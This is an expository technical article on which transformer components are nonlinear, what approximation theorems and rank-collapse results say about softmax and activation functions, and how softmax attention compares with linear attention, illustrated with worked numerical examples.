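# Nonlinear components in transformers: what they add to expressiveness and what they cost interpretability

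## Which parts of a transformer are linear and which are not

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). In the form that most language models use, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Almost all of its arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which is linear, meaning that doubling the input doubles the output and that the output for the sum of two inputs is the sum of their separate outputs. A matrix multiplication plus a constant vector is an affine map, which people in the field usually also call linear.

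The transformer's nonlinear components are the few operations that are not affine: the softmax in attention, the activation function in the feed-forward layers, normalization, and the products and gates in which one computed quantity multiplies another. They make up a tiny part of the computation. In one feed-forward layer of the 2017 base model, processing each token takes about 2.1 million multiplications by weights and 2,048 evaluations of a nonlinear function, or roughly one evaluation for every thousand multiplications.

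### One block, step by step

The model first looks up each token in a learned table, the embedding, and gets back a vector of d numbers (512 in the 2017 base model). From then on every position in the sequence has one such vector, and in most current models each layer changes it only by adding something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. A block adds to it twice:

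x′ = x + Attention(Norm(x))

x″ = x′ + FFN(Norm(x′))

GPT-2, the OpenAI language model used in much of the research in this area, has this order. The 2017 model normalized after each addition, so the running sum itself went through a nonlinear step at every layer.

Attention moves information between positions. Three learned matrices turn the vector at position i into a query q_i = W_Q x_i, a key k_i = W_K x_i and a value v_i = W_V x_i, all of them linear. The model then computes a score for each pair of positions,

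s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_k

where d_k is the length of the query vector. The division is there because dot products of longer vectors tend to be larger. In a language model a mask also sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so that no prediction can draw on text to its right. Softmax turns each row of scores into weights that are positive and sum to one:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_l exp(s_il)

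These weights, A_ij, form the attention pattern. The output at position i is the weighted average Σ_j A_ij v_j, which a fourth matrix, W_O, maps back into the residual stream. Several of these units, called heads, run in parallel (eight in the 2017 base model), and the model sums their outputs.

Softmax is not linear, because doubling its inputs does not double its outputs. Scores of 0 and ln 3 give weights of 1/4 and 3/4, but doubling the scores gives weights of 1/10 and 9/10. Attention has two more nonlinear steps that are easier to miss. It multiplies queries by keys to compute the scores, and weights by values to compute the average, and both factors in each product depend on the input. Attention would therefore still be nonlinear without the softmax.

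The feed-forward layer, or MLP, processes each position separately:

FFN(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The first matrix maps the vector to a larger set of hidden units (2,048 of them in the 2017 base model), the activation function φ acts on each hidden unit alone, and the second matrix maps the result back to d numbers. Three choices of φ are common:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z) = z · 1(z > 0)

GELU(z) = z · Φ(z)

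SiLU(z) = z · σ(z), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here 1(z > 0) is one for positive z and zero otherwise, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point out in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* that each function multiplies its input by a factor between zero and one that depends on the input. For ReLU the factor is either zero or one, and for the other two it varies smoothly. At z = 1, ReLU, GELU and SiLU give 1, 0.84 and 0.73, and at z = −1 they give 0, −0.16 and −0.27. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that, unlike ReLU, SiLU drops below zero for negative z and then rises back towards zero as z falls further. Some papers call SiLU "Swish".

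Many recent models replace this layer with a gated one. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several versions, including SwiGLU:

FFN(x) = W₂ (SiLU(Wx) ⊙ Vx)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors. A gated layer has three matrices where the ordinary one has two, so Shazeer cut the number of hidden units from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the comparison fair. On a task of filling in missing text, the held-out loss fell from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with SwiGLU. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, therefore fell from about 5.35 to 5.13. The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families all adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). Shazeer attributed its success to "divine benevolence", and six years later *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood.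 Without the SiLU, the layer becomes W₂(Wx ⊙ Vx), a bilinear layer in which each hidden unit is the product of two linear projections.

That leaves normalization. The version in LLaMA-style models is RMSNorm, from Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / RMS(x), with RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d)

The vector γ is learned. The older LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the entries, then divides by their standard deviation. Subtracting the mean is linear, so only the division is nonlinear in both RMSNorm and LayerNorm. With every entry of γ set to one, RMSNorm maps both (3, 4) and (6, 8) to (0.85, 1.13), whereas a linear map would double the output for the second. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that every output lies on one fixed ellipsoid. RMSNorm's output therefore depends on the direction of the input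 vector but not on its length.

After the last block, one more matrix turns the residual stream into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and a final softmax turns the logits into probabilities. This softmax keeps the logits in order, so it doesn't change which token ranks highest.

| Operation | Formula | Affine in its input? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding and output matrices | Wx | yes |
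| Query, key, value and output maps | W_Q x, W_K x, W_V x, W_O x | yes |
| Attention score | q_i · k_j / √d_k | no, a product of two activations |
| Softmax | exp(s_ij) / Σ_l exp(s_il) | no |
| Weighted average of values | Σ_j A_ij v_j | no, a product of two activations |
| Addition to the residual stream | x + output | yes |
| Feed-forward matrices | W₁x + b₁ | yes |
| Activation function | ReLU, GELU, SiLU | no |
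| Gate in SwiGLU or a bilinear layer | u ⊙ v | no, a product of two activations |
| Normalization | γ ⊙ x / RMS(x) | no |

("Activation" here means any number or vector that the network computes from its input, as opposed to a weight, which stays the same after training.)

### Why a stack of linear layers is one linear layer

Suppose someone deletes φ from the feed-forward layer. What remains is

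W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

which is a single matrix and a single constant. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, writes this out for GPT-2, where the two matrices hold 8d² weights between them and the matrix they collapse into holds d². So seven eighths of the weights buy nothing. Adding the input back, as the residual stream does, gives (I + A)x + b, where A is the collapsed matrix and b the collapsed constant, and this is affine again. A hundred such layers in a row are still one affine map. A network without activation functions is, in Hendrycks and Gimpel's phrase, a "deep linear classifier".

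How bad is it to be stuck with an affine map? The standard example is XOR, the function of two bits that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Any affine function of two inputs has the form f(a, b) = ua + vb + c, and therefore

f(0,0) + f(1,1) = u + v + 2c = f(0,1) + f(1,0)

For XOR, the left side is 0 + 0 and the right side is 1 + 1, so no choice of u, v and c works. Using a threshold doesn't help either. If the score only had to be above some threshold when XOR is 1 and at or below it when XOR is 0, the right side would still have to exceed the left. The best affine fit, in the least-squares sense, outputs 1/2 for all four inputs.

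This pattern is common in language. "Good" and "not bad" are praise, while "bad" and "not good" are criticism. Suppose a model scores sentiment by adding one number if "not" is present and another if "bad" replaces "good". The two phrases of praise must then have the same total score as the two phrases of criticism, so the model must get at least one of the four wrong.

Two ReLUs are enough to solve XOR:

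ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

On (1,0) the first term is 1 and the second is 0, on (0,1) it is the other way round, and on (0,0) and (1,1) both are 0. One product is also enough:

a + b − 2ab

The two formulas agree on the four binary inputs but differ in between. At a = b = 1/2, the ReLU version gives 0 and the product version gives 1/2. The ReLU version is |a − b|, which has two flat pieces that meet along the line a = b, while the product version is a smooth curved surface. A bilinear layer can produce the correct four outputs with one hidden unit. If both of the unit's projections are a − b, their product is (a − b)², which equals 0, 1, 1, 0 on the four inputs.

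### Three meanings of "linear"

Papers about transformers use the word for at least three different properties, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

The plain meaning is linear in the input, which holds for the query map and for addition to the residual stream.

A weaker property is linearity with something else held fixed. ReLU, for example, is z times a switch that is either 0 or 1 on any one input, and with the switch fixed at that value, the function is linear. Elhage and colleagues describe a similar thought experiment for attention, in which one runs the model once and records every attention pattern, then runs it again with the recorded patterns in place of computed ones. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. Their models had no feed-forward layers, and they set normalization aside. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language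 Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, apply the idea to more components in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They freeze the attention pattern, the denominator of RMSNorm and the factor σ(z) in SiLU at their values on one particular input. This gives them a locally faithful linear replacement for the model, which they use to work out which units mattered.

A frozen nonlinearity is only guaranteed to be right on the input that supplied the frozen values. For example, in the ReLU solution to XOR, the first unit is on and the second is off for the input (1,0). Freezing the units in those states leaves the formula a − b, which is correct on (1,0) but gives −1 on (0,1), where the answer should be 1.

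Any nonlinearity can be frozen on a single input, but more of the result carries over to other inputs for attention than for feed-forward layers. Freezing an attention head leaves the same matrix, W_O W_V, whatever the text, and only the averaging weights vary. Freezing a feed-forward layer leaves W₂ diag(g) W₁, where g lists one frozen factor for each of several thousand hidden units, so the matrix itself differs from token to token. This explains why Elhage and colleagues wrote that the GELU prevented them from linearizing feed-forward layers as they had linearized attention, even though Arora and colleagues freeze SiLU without trouble.

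The third property is being polynomial in the input. The product solution to XOR is quadratic. It is linear in a for any fixed b and in b for any fixed a, hence the name "bilinear", but it is not linear in a and b jointly.

Linear attention is the case where all this gets tangled. The term refers to attention with the softmax taken out, so that the raw scores serve as weights. If X is the matrix whose columns are the token vectors, and M = W_KᵀW_Q, the whole operation before the output map is

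W_V X (XᵀMX)

X occurs three times, so each output is a cubic polynomial in the whole sequence. *Algebraic Invariants of Lightning Self-Attention* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) sets this out in detail ("lightning self-attention" is another name for this kind of attention). Every term takes two factors from one token in the context, through its key and its value, and one factor from the token whose output the layer is computing, through its query.

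In a toy attention layer without softmax, with two tokens that are single numbers and all weights equal to 1, the output at the second position is x₂(x₁² + x₂²). For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the output is 10. Doubling both tokens raises it to 80, eight times as much, because the expression is cubic. Doubling only the query at the second position, with all keys and values fixed, gives 20, because the layer is linear in the query for a fixed context. Changing the second token itself has a cubic effect because the token also contributes a key and a value to the sum, which produces the x₂³ term.

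The cubic is rather restricted. Alexandr and colleagues count the terms and find that, for long sequences, the share of all possible cubic terms that can occur anywhere in the output is inversely proportional to the sequence length. With a thousand tokens and vectors of realistic size, the share is about 0.3%.

Some models called "linear" are not linear in their input. *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* (2025) uses "linear Transformer" to mean a stack of only linear attention layers. Such a stack computes a polynomial function, and Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024) study these functions with algebraic geometry in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*. The degree triples with every layer, so a twelve-layer linear Transformer can be a polynomial of degree 531,441.

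### What there is to find out

A network needs some nonlinearity to compute XOR, but this explains little about why a transformer needs each of its nonlinear components. Part of that question is about expressiveness, the set of functions an architecture can represent with some choice of weights, possibly under a size limit. Expressiveness doesn't cover whether training can find those weights, so a component may be useful because it makes training easier, even if it doesn't let the network represent any new functions.

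*The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (Philipp, 2021) treats nonlinearity as a matter of degree and proposes a single number to measure it. Philipp reports that this number's value before training predicts a network's test error after training, though his experiments covered fully connected and convolutional networks, not transformers. In a trained transformer, a feed-forward layer may contain thousands of GELUs and still behave almost linearly on the text it receives. To test how much the model needs a layer's nonlinearity, Balogh replaces the layer with the affine map that best predicts its outputs from its inputs, then measures how much perplexity rises.

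Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse engineer the computations inside a trained network into steps that a person can follow. They look for features, which are properties of the input that the model represents, usually as directions in activation space, and for circuits, which are the subsets of units and connections that account for a given behaviour. Freezing the nonlinearities helps with only one input at a time, because the frozen values change with the next input. Sparse nonlinearity may also make a model easier to interpret. If only ten of a layer's 2,048 ReLUs are on for a given token, the layer's output is a sum of ten vectors and a constant, and a person could conceivably look at all ten. Researchers also try to make the connections between units sparse, so that each unit depends on few others.

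The two solutions to XOR show how that choice affects interpretability. The ReLU version has at most one unit active on any input, and it splits into two cases, "a without b" and "b without a". The product version is a single formula for all inputs, with one interaction term, −2ab, whose coefficient anyone can read from the weights without running the network.

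## What the approximation theorems say about softmax and activation functions

A claim that a transformer needs some nonlinear component can mean that without it no choice of weights would represent the target function, that the network would have to be much larger, or that training wouldn't find the right weights. Approximation theorems are mostly about the first meaning, though some also bound how large the network must be.

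The usual standard is universal approximation. An architecture is universal for a class of functions if, for every function in the class and every tolerance, some network with that architecture approximates the function to within that tolerance. The class is normally the continuous functions on a bounded region.

### One hidden layer

Leshno, Lin, Pinkus and Schocken showed in 1993 that, under mild conditions, a feed-forward network with one hidden layer is universal exactly when its activation function φ is not a polynomial, provided the hidden layer can be as wide as necessary.

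A network with one hidden layer and a polynomial activation φ cannot approximate every continuous function, however wide the layer is. If φ has degree k, then every hidden unit φ(w·x + b) is a polynomial of degree at most k in the input, and so is any weighted sum of hidden units. With φ(z) = z², for example, even a layer of a million units computes a polynomial of degree at most 2, which cannot approximate x³ arbitrarily well on an interval.

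The other half is less obvious, but for smooth functions there is a short argument. A smooth φ that isn't a polynomial always has some point b at which none of its derivatives is zero. For a small number h,

[φ(b + hx) − φ(b)] / h ≈ φ′(b) · x

[φ(b + hx) − 2φ(b) + φ(b − hx)] / h² ≈ φ″(b) · x²

Each left side is a weighted sum of a few hidden units. With more units, we can get x³, x⁴ and so on, and therefore any polynomial. Polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded interval. ReLU isn't smooth, but the argument for it is more direct, since sums of ReLUs can make any piecewise linear curve, and these curves can also approximate any such function.

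So ReLU, GELU and SiLU all qualify. A single bilinear layer doesn't, because its output is quadratic. Each further bilinear layer can double the degree, though, so a stack of unlimited depth can build any polynomial. Depth can also make up for width in ordinary networks. Hanin and Sellke proved that hidden layers of s + 1 units are enough for s inputs, as *Transformers Are Universally Consistent* (2025) recounts.

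### Cutting, coding and looking up

These results don't establish that transformers are universal, because a transformer's feed-forward layers process one position at a time, with the same weights at every position. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, proved that transformers can approximate any continuous function that maps a sequence of n vectors, each with d numbers, to another such sequence. Their proof uses blocks with two attention heads of dimension one and four ReLU units, without normalization, and only the number of blocks grows. Without information about position, shuffling the input tokens just shuffles the outputs in the same way, so their first theorem covers only functions with that symmetry. Adding a learned vector for each position removes the restriction.

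The proof divides the input space into small cubes of side δ and replaces the target function with one that is constant on each cube. The network must then perform three tasks.

Feed-forward layers first round every number down to a multiple of δ. Rounding requires a jump, which two ReLUs can approximate. The function (ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − ε))/ε is 0 for negative x, 1 for x above ε, and a steep ramp in between.

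Attention does the second job, giving every token a code that depends on the whole sequence. The word "I" must get different codes in "I am happy" and "I am Bob", because the later feed-forward layers receive only that code as input. Averaging the sequence isn't enough, since 0 and 0.75 have the same average as 0.25 and 0.5, so Yun and colleagues use heads that pick out the largest and smallest numbers in the sequence. Softmax can do this because scaling up the scores puts nearly all the weight on the highest one. For each multiple of δ in turn, one attention layer finds the tokens with that value and raises them by 1/δ times the gap between the largest and smallest numbers.

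In an example with δ = 1/4, the two tokens are the single numbers 0 and 0.5. The gap is 0.5, so the layer responsible for 0 moves the first token up to 2. The gap is now 1.5, so the layer responsible for 0.5 moves the second token up to 6.5. If the tokens had been 0.25 and 0.5, the same layers would have produced 1.25 and 3.5. This grid has six possible pairs of different values, and the larger resulting number is different for each pair. A last attention layer adds 64 times that larger number to both tokens. The token that started as 0.5 ends up as 422.5 if its neighbour was 0 and as 227.5 if its neighbour was 0.25.

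The third job is a lookup, in which more feed-forward layers map each code to the target function's corresponding output. In this proof, the feed-forward layers use the activation function to divide up the input and store the outputs, and the attention layers use the softmax to compare tokens with each other.

Yun and colleagues point out that anything else that produces distinct codes could replace the attention. They tried substitutes that need less computation in the 12-layer version of BERT, Google's language model from 2018, although they didn't expect these to produce fully distinct codes. Replacing the first one or two attention layers with convolutions, which mix neighbouring positions using fixed weights and no softmax, improved performance, but replacing more hurt it. This suggests that a real model doesn't need a softmax in every layer.

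The construction is absurdly large. The number of blocks grows as

n · (1/δ)^(dn) / n!

For ten single-number tokens, each rounded to one of 100 levels, this comes to about 3 × 10¹⁴ blocks, whereas GPT-3 has 96. A cleverer proof wouldn't reduce the number much, because a function that only has to be continuous can take nearly unrelated values on different cubes, and the network has to store all of them. Yun and colleagues conclude that their parameter count is the best possible in order of magnitude.

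### Swapping one activation function for another

The proof uses ReLU, and many transformers use GELU. For questions of this kind the difference hardly matters. Since GELU(z) = zΦ(z), scaling the input up by a factor γ and the output down by the same factor gives

GELU(γx)/γ = x · Φ(γx)

This differs from ReLU(x) by |x|Φ(−γ|x|) for every x. The gap is largest at |x| ≈ 0.75/γ, where it is about 0.17/γ, so with γ = 100 the two functions are never more than 0.0017 apart. Multiplying W₁ and b₁ by γ and dividing W₂ by γ absorbs the scaling into the weights, so GELU networks of the same size can approximate any ReLU network arbitrarily closely.

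Huben and Morris (2023) report in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* that SiLU also works, with a gap of at most 0.2785/γ.

Replacing GELU with ReLU requires a larger network, because a single ReLU can't reproduce GELU's curve. About eighty ReLUs, with kinks 0.1 apart between −4 and 4, match it to within 0.001. Either swap preserves universality, but only replacing ReLU with GELU preserves the network's size. GELU's curvature near zero is also useful in itself, for example for multiplying two numbers.

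### An attention head that acts as a SiLU unit

Huben and Morris show that attention heads can compute everything a feed-forward layer computes, so the separation of roles between the two in Yun and colleagues' proof isn't necessary.

They add one extra token with fixed content to the sequence. Consider a head that, at each position, can put weight only on that position and on the extra token. Let x be the number that the feed-forward layer would have passed to its activation function at some hidden unit. Give the position itself a score of x and a value of x, and give the extra token a score of 0 and a value of 0. The softmax weights are e^x/(e^x + 1) and 1/(e^x + 1), so the head outputs

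x · e^x/(e^x + 1) + 0 · 1/(e^x + 1) = x · σ(x) = SiLU(x)

At x = 1 the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is 0.73. (Huben and Morris use scores of 0 and −x instead, which give the same weights because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the softmax.) The head's output matrix then writes the result into the residual stream, as the hidden unit's column of W₂ would have.

One such head replaces one hidden unit. The match is exact if the activation function is SiLU. GELU can be approximated by SiLU(1.702x)/1.702, which is never off by more than about 0.02. Replacing the hidden units in every layer turns a transformer with MLPs into an attention-only transformer. In GPT-3, which has 96 heads per layer, this would require 49,152 more heads in each layer.

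Huben and Morris hoped that this conversion would help interpretability researchers, who had made more progress on attention than on MLPs. GPT-3's feed-forward layers have twice as many parameters as its attention layers, but converting them would produce about 500 times as many heads as the attention layers have. This helps explain why MLPs are harder to interpret. The conversion doesn't remove any nonlinearity, because it replaces the SiLU for each hidden unit and position with a two-way softmax.

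### Softmax without any feed-forward layer

Yun and colleagues' theorem and the SiLU head together imply that attention-only transformers can be universal if they are deep enough and have the extra token. Two papers from 2025 show that far fewer layers are enough.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention*, need two. Their basic component is a head that imitates a clipped ReLU, a function that equals z between two limits a and b and stays flat outside them. They place p evenly spaced anchor points L₀, L₁, … between the limits and give each anchor a position of its own in an enlarged sequence. The head's scores are highest for the anchor nearest to z. This is possible because

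−(z − L_k)² = 2zL_k − L_k² − z²

and the z² is the same for all anchors, so the softmax ignores it. What remains is linear in z, and a product of a query and a key can compute it. The value at each anchor is the anchor's own position. With ten anchors at 0, 0.1, …, 0.9, an input of 0.37 gives roughly 0.4, an input of −3 gives 0 and an input of 5 gives 0.9. The clipping comes for free, since an input beyond the last anchor still has the last anchor as its nearest. The error is at most (b − a)/p plus a softmax term that shrinks exponentially as the scores grow.

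The rest of the argument follows the classical one. Clipped ReLUs can form bump functions, each close to 1 near one grid point and close to 0 elsewhere. The first attention layer computes these bumps, and the second selects the stored output for the grid point nearest the input.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Mechanism, Max-Affine Partition, and Universal Approximation*, go further and use a single head in a single layer. They string the whole input sequence together into one long vector Z and compare it with every grid point v_j at once, using the score

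v_j · Z − ½‖v_j‖²

The same technique gives the highest score to v_j, the grid point nearest to Z. The value stored there is the target function's output at v_j, so the head acts as a lookup table and returns that output.

Both results depend on assumptions that an ordinary transformer doesn't meet. They fix the sequence length, and they apply a linear map before the attention that can mix positions freely and add new ones. In a real transformer, only the attention pattern mixes positions. The networks are also no smaller than before. Hu and colleagues' first layer has d heads for every point of a grid that covers the entire input. For the earlier example of ten numbers at 100 levels each, that makes at least 10²⁰ heads.

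Liu and colleagues give a more realistic bound for inputs that occupy only a small part of the space. If the target function never changes more than L times as fast as its input, and N balls of radius ε/(3L) cover all the inputs that can occur, then a number of parameters proportional to d · n · N is enough for an error of ε. The construction is still a lookup table with one entry per ball, and the values stored for one region don't help approximate the function in another.

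Still, attention is the only nonlinear component in these constructions, and its softmax is essential. Without the softmax, a fixed number of attention layers computes a polynomial of fixed degree, which fails to be universal for the same reason as the squaring activation.

### Rank collapse

In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved that stacking attention layers without the other components can fail badly. They removed the MLPs and the skip connections (the additions that carry the residual stream past each layer), so that each layer's output replaced its input. Under a condition on the weights, all positions then converge extremely fast to the same vector. They call this rank collapse, because a matrix whose rows are all equal has rank one.

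A toy case shows the mechanism. Take two tokens, the numbers −r and r, and one head with all weights equal to 1. The second token's scores are −r² and r², and its new value works out at

r · tanh(r²)

which is about r³ when r is small. By symmetry the first token becomes the negative of this. Starting from r = 0.5, successive layers give 0.12, then 0.0018, then 0.000000006.

Two effects combine here. Each output is a weighted average, and averaging pulls tokens together. With fixed weights, that alone would shrink the differences by a constant factor per layer. But as the tokens grow more alike, so do the weights with which different positions average, and the next layer pulls harder. Dong and colleagues' general bound has the same cubic character:

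‖res(output)‖ ≤ (4βH/√d_k)^((3^L − 1)/2) · ‖res(X)‖^(3^L)

Here res(X) is what remains of the token matrix after subtracting the closest matrix that has the same vector at every position, H is the number of heads, L is the number of layers, and β limits the size of the weight matrices. The collapse is called doubly exponential because of the exponent 3^L.

The bound guarantees collapse only when the initial differences are small and 4βH is less than √d_k. Dong and colleagues saw collapse well outside that range in their experiments, but large weights can prevent it. In the toy case, the gap between tokens at −2 and 2 shrinks by less than 0.1% in the first layer, and if the value weight is 2 instead of 1, tokens at −0.8 and 0.8 move apart. This is consistent with the universality results, whose heads need very large scores to single out one anchor.

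With skip connections, the toy tokens instead go from 0.5 to 0.62 and then to 0.85. Dong and colleagues explain this by expanding the network into a sum of paths. At each layer, a path either passes through one head or bypasses the layer. The path that bypasses every layer is the input itself, which stays the same at any depth. They also isolated paths of different lengths in small transformers trained on three tasks: memorizing random labels, sorting letters, and finding which points lie on a convex hull. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65, respectively, while long paths did little better than guessing.

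MLPs help less. They add a factor to the bound for how far they can stretch distances, which slows the collapse but doesn't change the exponent. An MLP applies the same function at every position, so once two positions hold identical vectors, it can't separate them again. When Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections from BERT and two related models, ALBERT and XLNet, the positions collapsed quickly with or without the MLPs. They caution that this test puts the MLPs at a disadvantage, because they receive inputs unlike any they had in training.

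They also argue that normalization plays no role in collapse, since it can't raise the rank of a matrix. This seems hasty, because collapse means that the differences between tokens become small, and normalization can enlarge small differences. In the toy case, RMSNorm after each layer would return the tokens to −1 and 1, though only because they point in opposite directions.

The main protection against collapse is therefore the skip connection, which is linear because it is just an addition. An experiment that removes MLPs or skip connections to isolate the softmax's contribution may measure collapse instead. Huben and Morris's conversion also needs skip connections, but for a different reason. Its heads output zero at the extra token, so without a skip connection the token's fixed content would be lost by the next layer.

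### Size, precision and training

Universality is a weak basis for explaining transformers. *Is In-Context Universality Enough?* (2025) argues that plain MLPs are also universal in context, meaning for functions that take a whole context as input, so universality can't be what sets transformers apart. The constructions above are all lookup tables of some sort, and they are large because they must handle every continuous function, however erratic. Trained transformers are far smaller, so the functions they compute must have regularities that a lookup table doesn't use. We learn little from these theorems about what a softmax or a GELU contributes to a network of realistic size.

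Another gap is that the proofs treat activations as exact real numbers. In Yun and colleagues' construction, a single number has to encode a token and its entire context. If the input is ten tokens, each a single number with 100 possible levels, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ possible sets of ten different values. Each set needs ten codes, but a 32-bit number can take only about 4.3 × 10⁹ values. A real model could spread the code over hundreds of numbers, but that would be a different construction.

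Huben and Morris's construction has a similar problem. Their SiLU heads need an unusual mask, and they prove that the weights can simulate it by adding a large constant to the permitted scores. A constant guaranteed to suffice for GPT-2 is above a billion. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers of that size are at least 64 apart, so rounding would erase the ordinary differences between scores that the head depends on.

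Liu and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent may not find the weights their proof constructs. Hu and colleagues trained two-layer attention-only models from random weights to imitate a ReLU network. The error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of heads, but the target network had only ten hidden units.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) show more cleanly, in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, that a transformer can fail to learn something it can represent. They trained small GELU transformers on number sequences in which each term is a fixed combination of the previous two, modulo 127. The model had to work out from each sequence which of several rules applied. Every model they tried, including larger ones, failed when trained on four rules at once, but a two-layer model learned all four when the rules were introduced one at a time.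 The same two-layer architecture had failed under joint training, so expressiveness can't have been the obstacle.

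## What softmax attention can do that linear attention cannot

Comparing softmax attention with linear attention, which has no softmax, is one way to find out what the softmax adds to a model of realistic size. Researchers developed linear attention to save computation. Doubling the length of a text doubles the computation for linear attention but quadruples it for softmax attention, which scores every pair of tokens.

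### A memory of fixed size

With the raw scores as weights, the output at position t is

o_t = Σ_{s≤t} (q_t · k_s) v_s

Every term contains the same query, so the query can come out of the sum:

o_t = H_t q_t, with H_t = H_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

Once a linear attention layer has added a token's term to the matrix H, it no longer needs that token's key or value. If keys and values have 128 entries each, H has 16,384 entries, whether the text has ten tokens or a million. Softmax attention has to keep every key and value, which is 256 numbers per token, so its memory is larger than H once the text is longer than 64 tokens.

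If the keys are unit vectors at right angles to each other, each value can be read from H exactly. A query equal to k₃ returns only v₃, because its dot product with every other key is zero. But a 128-dimensional space can hold at most 128 such keys. Any further key overlaps with earlier ones, so reading out one value also adds scaled copies of others.

Many versions of linear attention apply a function φ to the query and the key separately and use φ(q) · φ(k) as the weight. *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (Mongaras and Larson, 2025) tests three: ReLU, cosine similarity, and elu(x) + 1, which equals x + 1 for positive x and e^x for negative x. These are still called linear attention, although φ can make them nonlinear in the query. Because φ(q) still factors out of the sum over keys, the memory has a fixed size. The exponential of q · k, which softmax attention uses, can't be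 written exactly as φ(q) · φ(k) with a finite-dimensional φ.

### What a low-rank score matrix rules out

For a text of n tokens, the scores form an n × n matrix, QKᵀ. It is the product of an n × d_k matrix and a d_k × n matrix, so its rank (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most d_k. With heads of dimension 128 and 1,000 tokens, 872 of the rows are linear combinations of the other 128.

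Suppose each of 1,000 positions should attend to a different one of 1,000 tokens, roughly as in copying a passage. The ideal attention matrix has a single 1 in every row and every column, so its rank is 1,000. The closest matrix of rank 128 has a total squared error of 872, compared with 1,000 for a matrix of zeros. Linear attention with a head size of 128 therefore can't come close to the ideal matrix.

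Softmax avoids this limit because it applies the exponential to each entry separately, which doesn't preserve rank. Take queries and keys that are single numbers, with values 0, 1 and 2 for both. The scores and their exponentials are

| Query | Scores for keys 0, 1, 2 | Exponentials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, e, e² |
| 2 | 0, 2, 4 | 1, e², e⁴ |

Every row of the score matrix is a multiple of (0, 1, 2), so the matrix has rank one. The three rows of exponentials are linearly independent, so they have rank three, and dividing each row by its sum doesn't change the rank.

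In principle, softmax attention can produce the copying pattern with two-dimensional keys, if the 1,000 keys are spaced evenly around a circle and each query points at its own key. But neighbouring keys are then so close together that the scores must be about 250,000 to put 99% of the weight on the right key. With more dimensions, much smaller scores are enough.

The mask in a language model can raise the rank by setting half the scores to zero, but the bound still holds for the block of scores between all queries after a given point in the text and all keys before it. The head can move information from the earlier positions to the later ones only through this block.

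### Powers of the score

The exponential is an infinite sum of powers:

exp(s) = 1 + s + s²/2 + s³/6 + …

Mongaras and Larson use this to write the numerator of softmax attention as a sum of infinitely many linear attentions. In two dimensions, for example,

(q · k)² = q₁²k₁² + 2q₁q₂k₁k₂ + q₂²k₂²

which is the dot product of (q₁², √2 q₁q₂, q₂²) with the same expression in k. The squared term is therefore linear attention on products of pairs of entries. In the construction of Mongaras and Larson, the n-th power needs a memory with d_k^n rows. For keys of 128 entries, that means 16,384 rows for the squares and about 2.1 million for the cubes. Ordinary linear attention is the term with the first power, the lowest one in which the query matters at all. (The constant term just adds up all the values.)

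The models had the architecture of Meta's Llama 2 and about 300 million parameters, and were trained on texts of 1,024 tokens. All the versions of linear attention had clearly higher loss than softmax. Adding powers one at a time lowered the loss smoothly, and with all powers up to the tenth it was practically the same as with softmax. Higher powers also helped when φ was ReLU or elu(x) + 1, but the loss never got as low as with softmax. They didn't help cosine attention, perhaps because its scores are too small for high powers to matter.

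Whether ten powers are enough depends on the size of the scores. For a score of 5, the terms up to the tenth power add up to 98.6% of the exponential, but for a score of 10 they reach only 58%. For a score of −5 they add up to 0.86, while the exponential is 0.007. So either most scores in these models were moderate, or the loss didn't depend much on the extreme ones. Loss is an average over all tokens, so failing at occasional precise lookups might not raise it much.

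### One match among a thousand tokens

Suppose that a query has a score of 10 with one matching token and a score of 0 with 999 others. Softmax gives the match a weight of

e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 999) = 0.957

Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, define the linear weight as 1 + score, which keeps the first two terms of the series. If we also divide by the total, the match gets

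11 / (11 + 999) = 0.011

To reach 0.957, the linear version would need a score of about 22,000.

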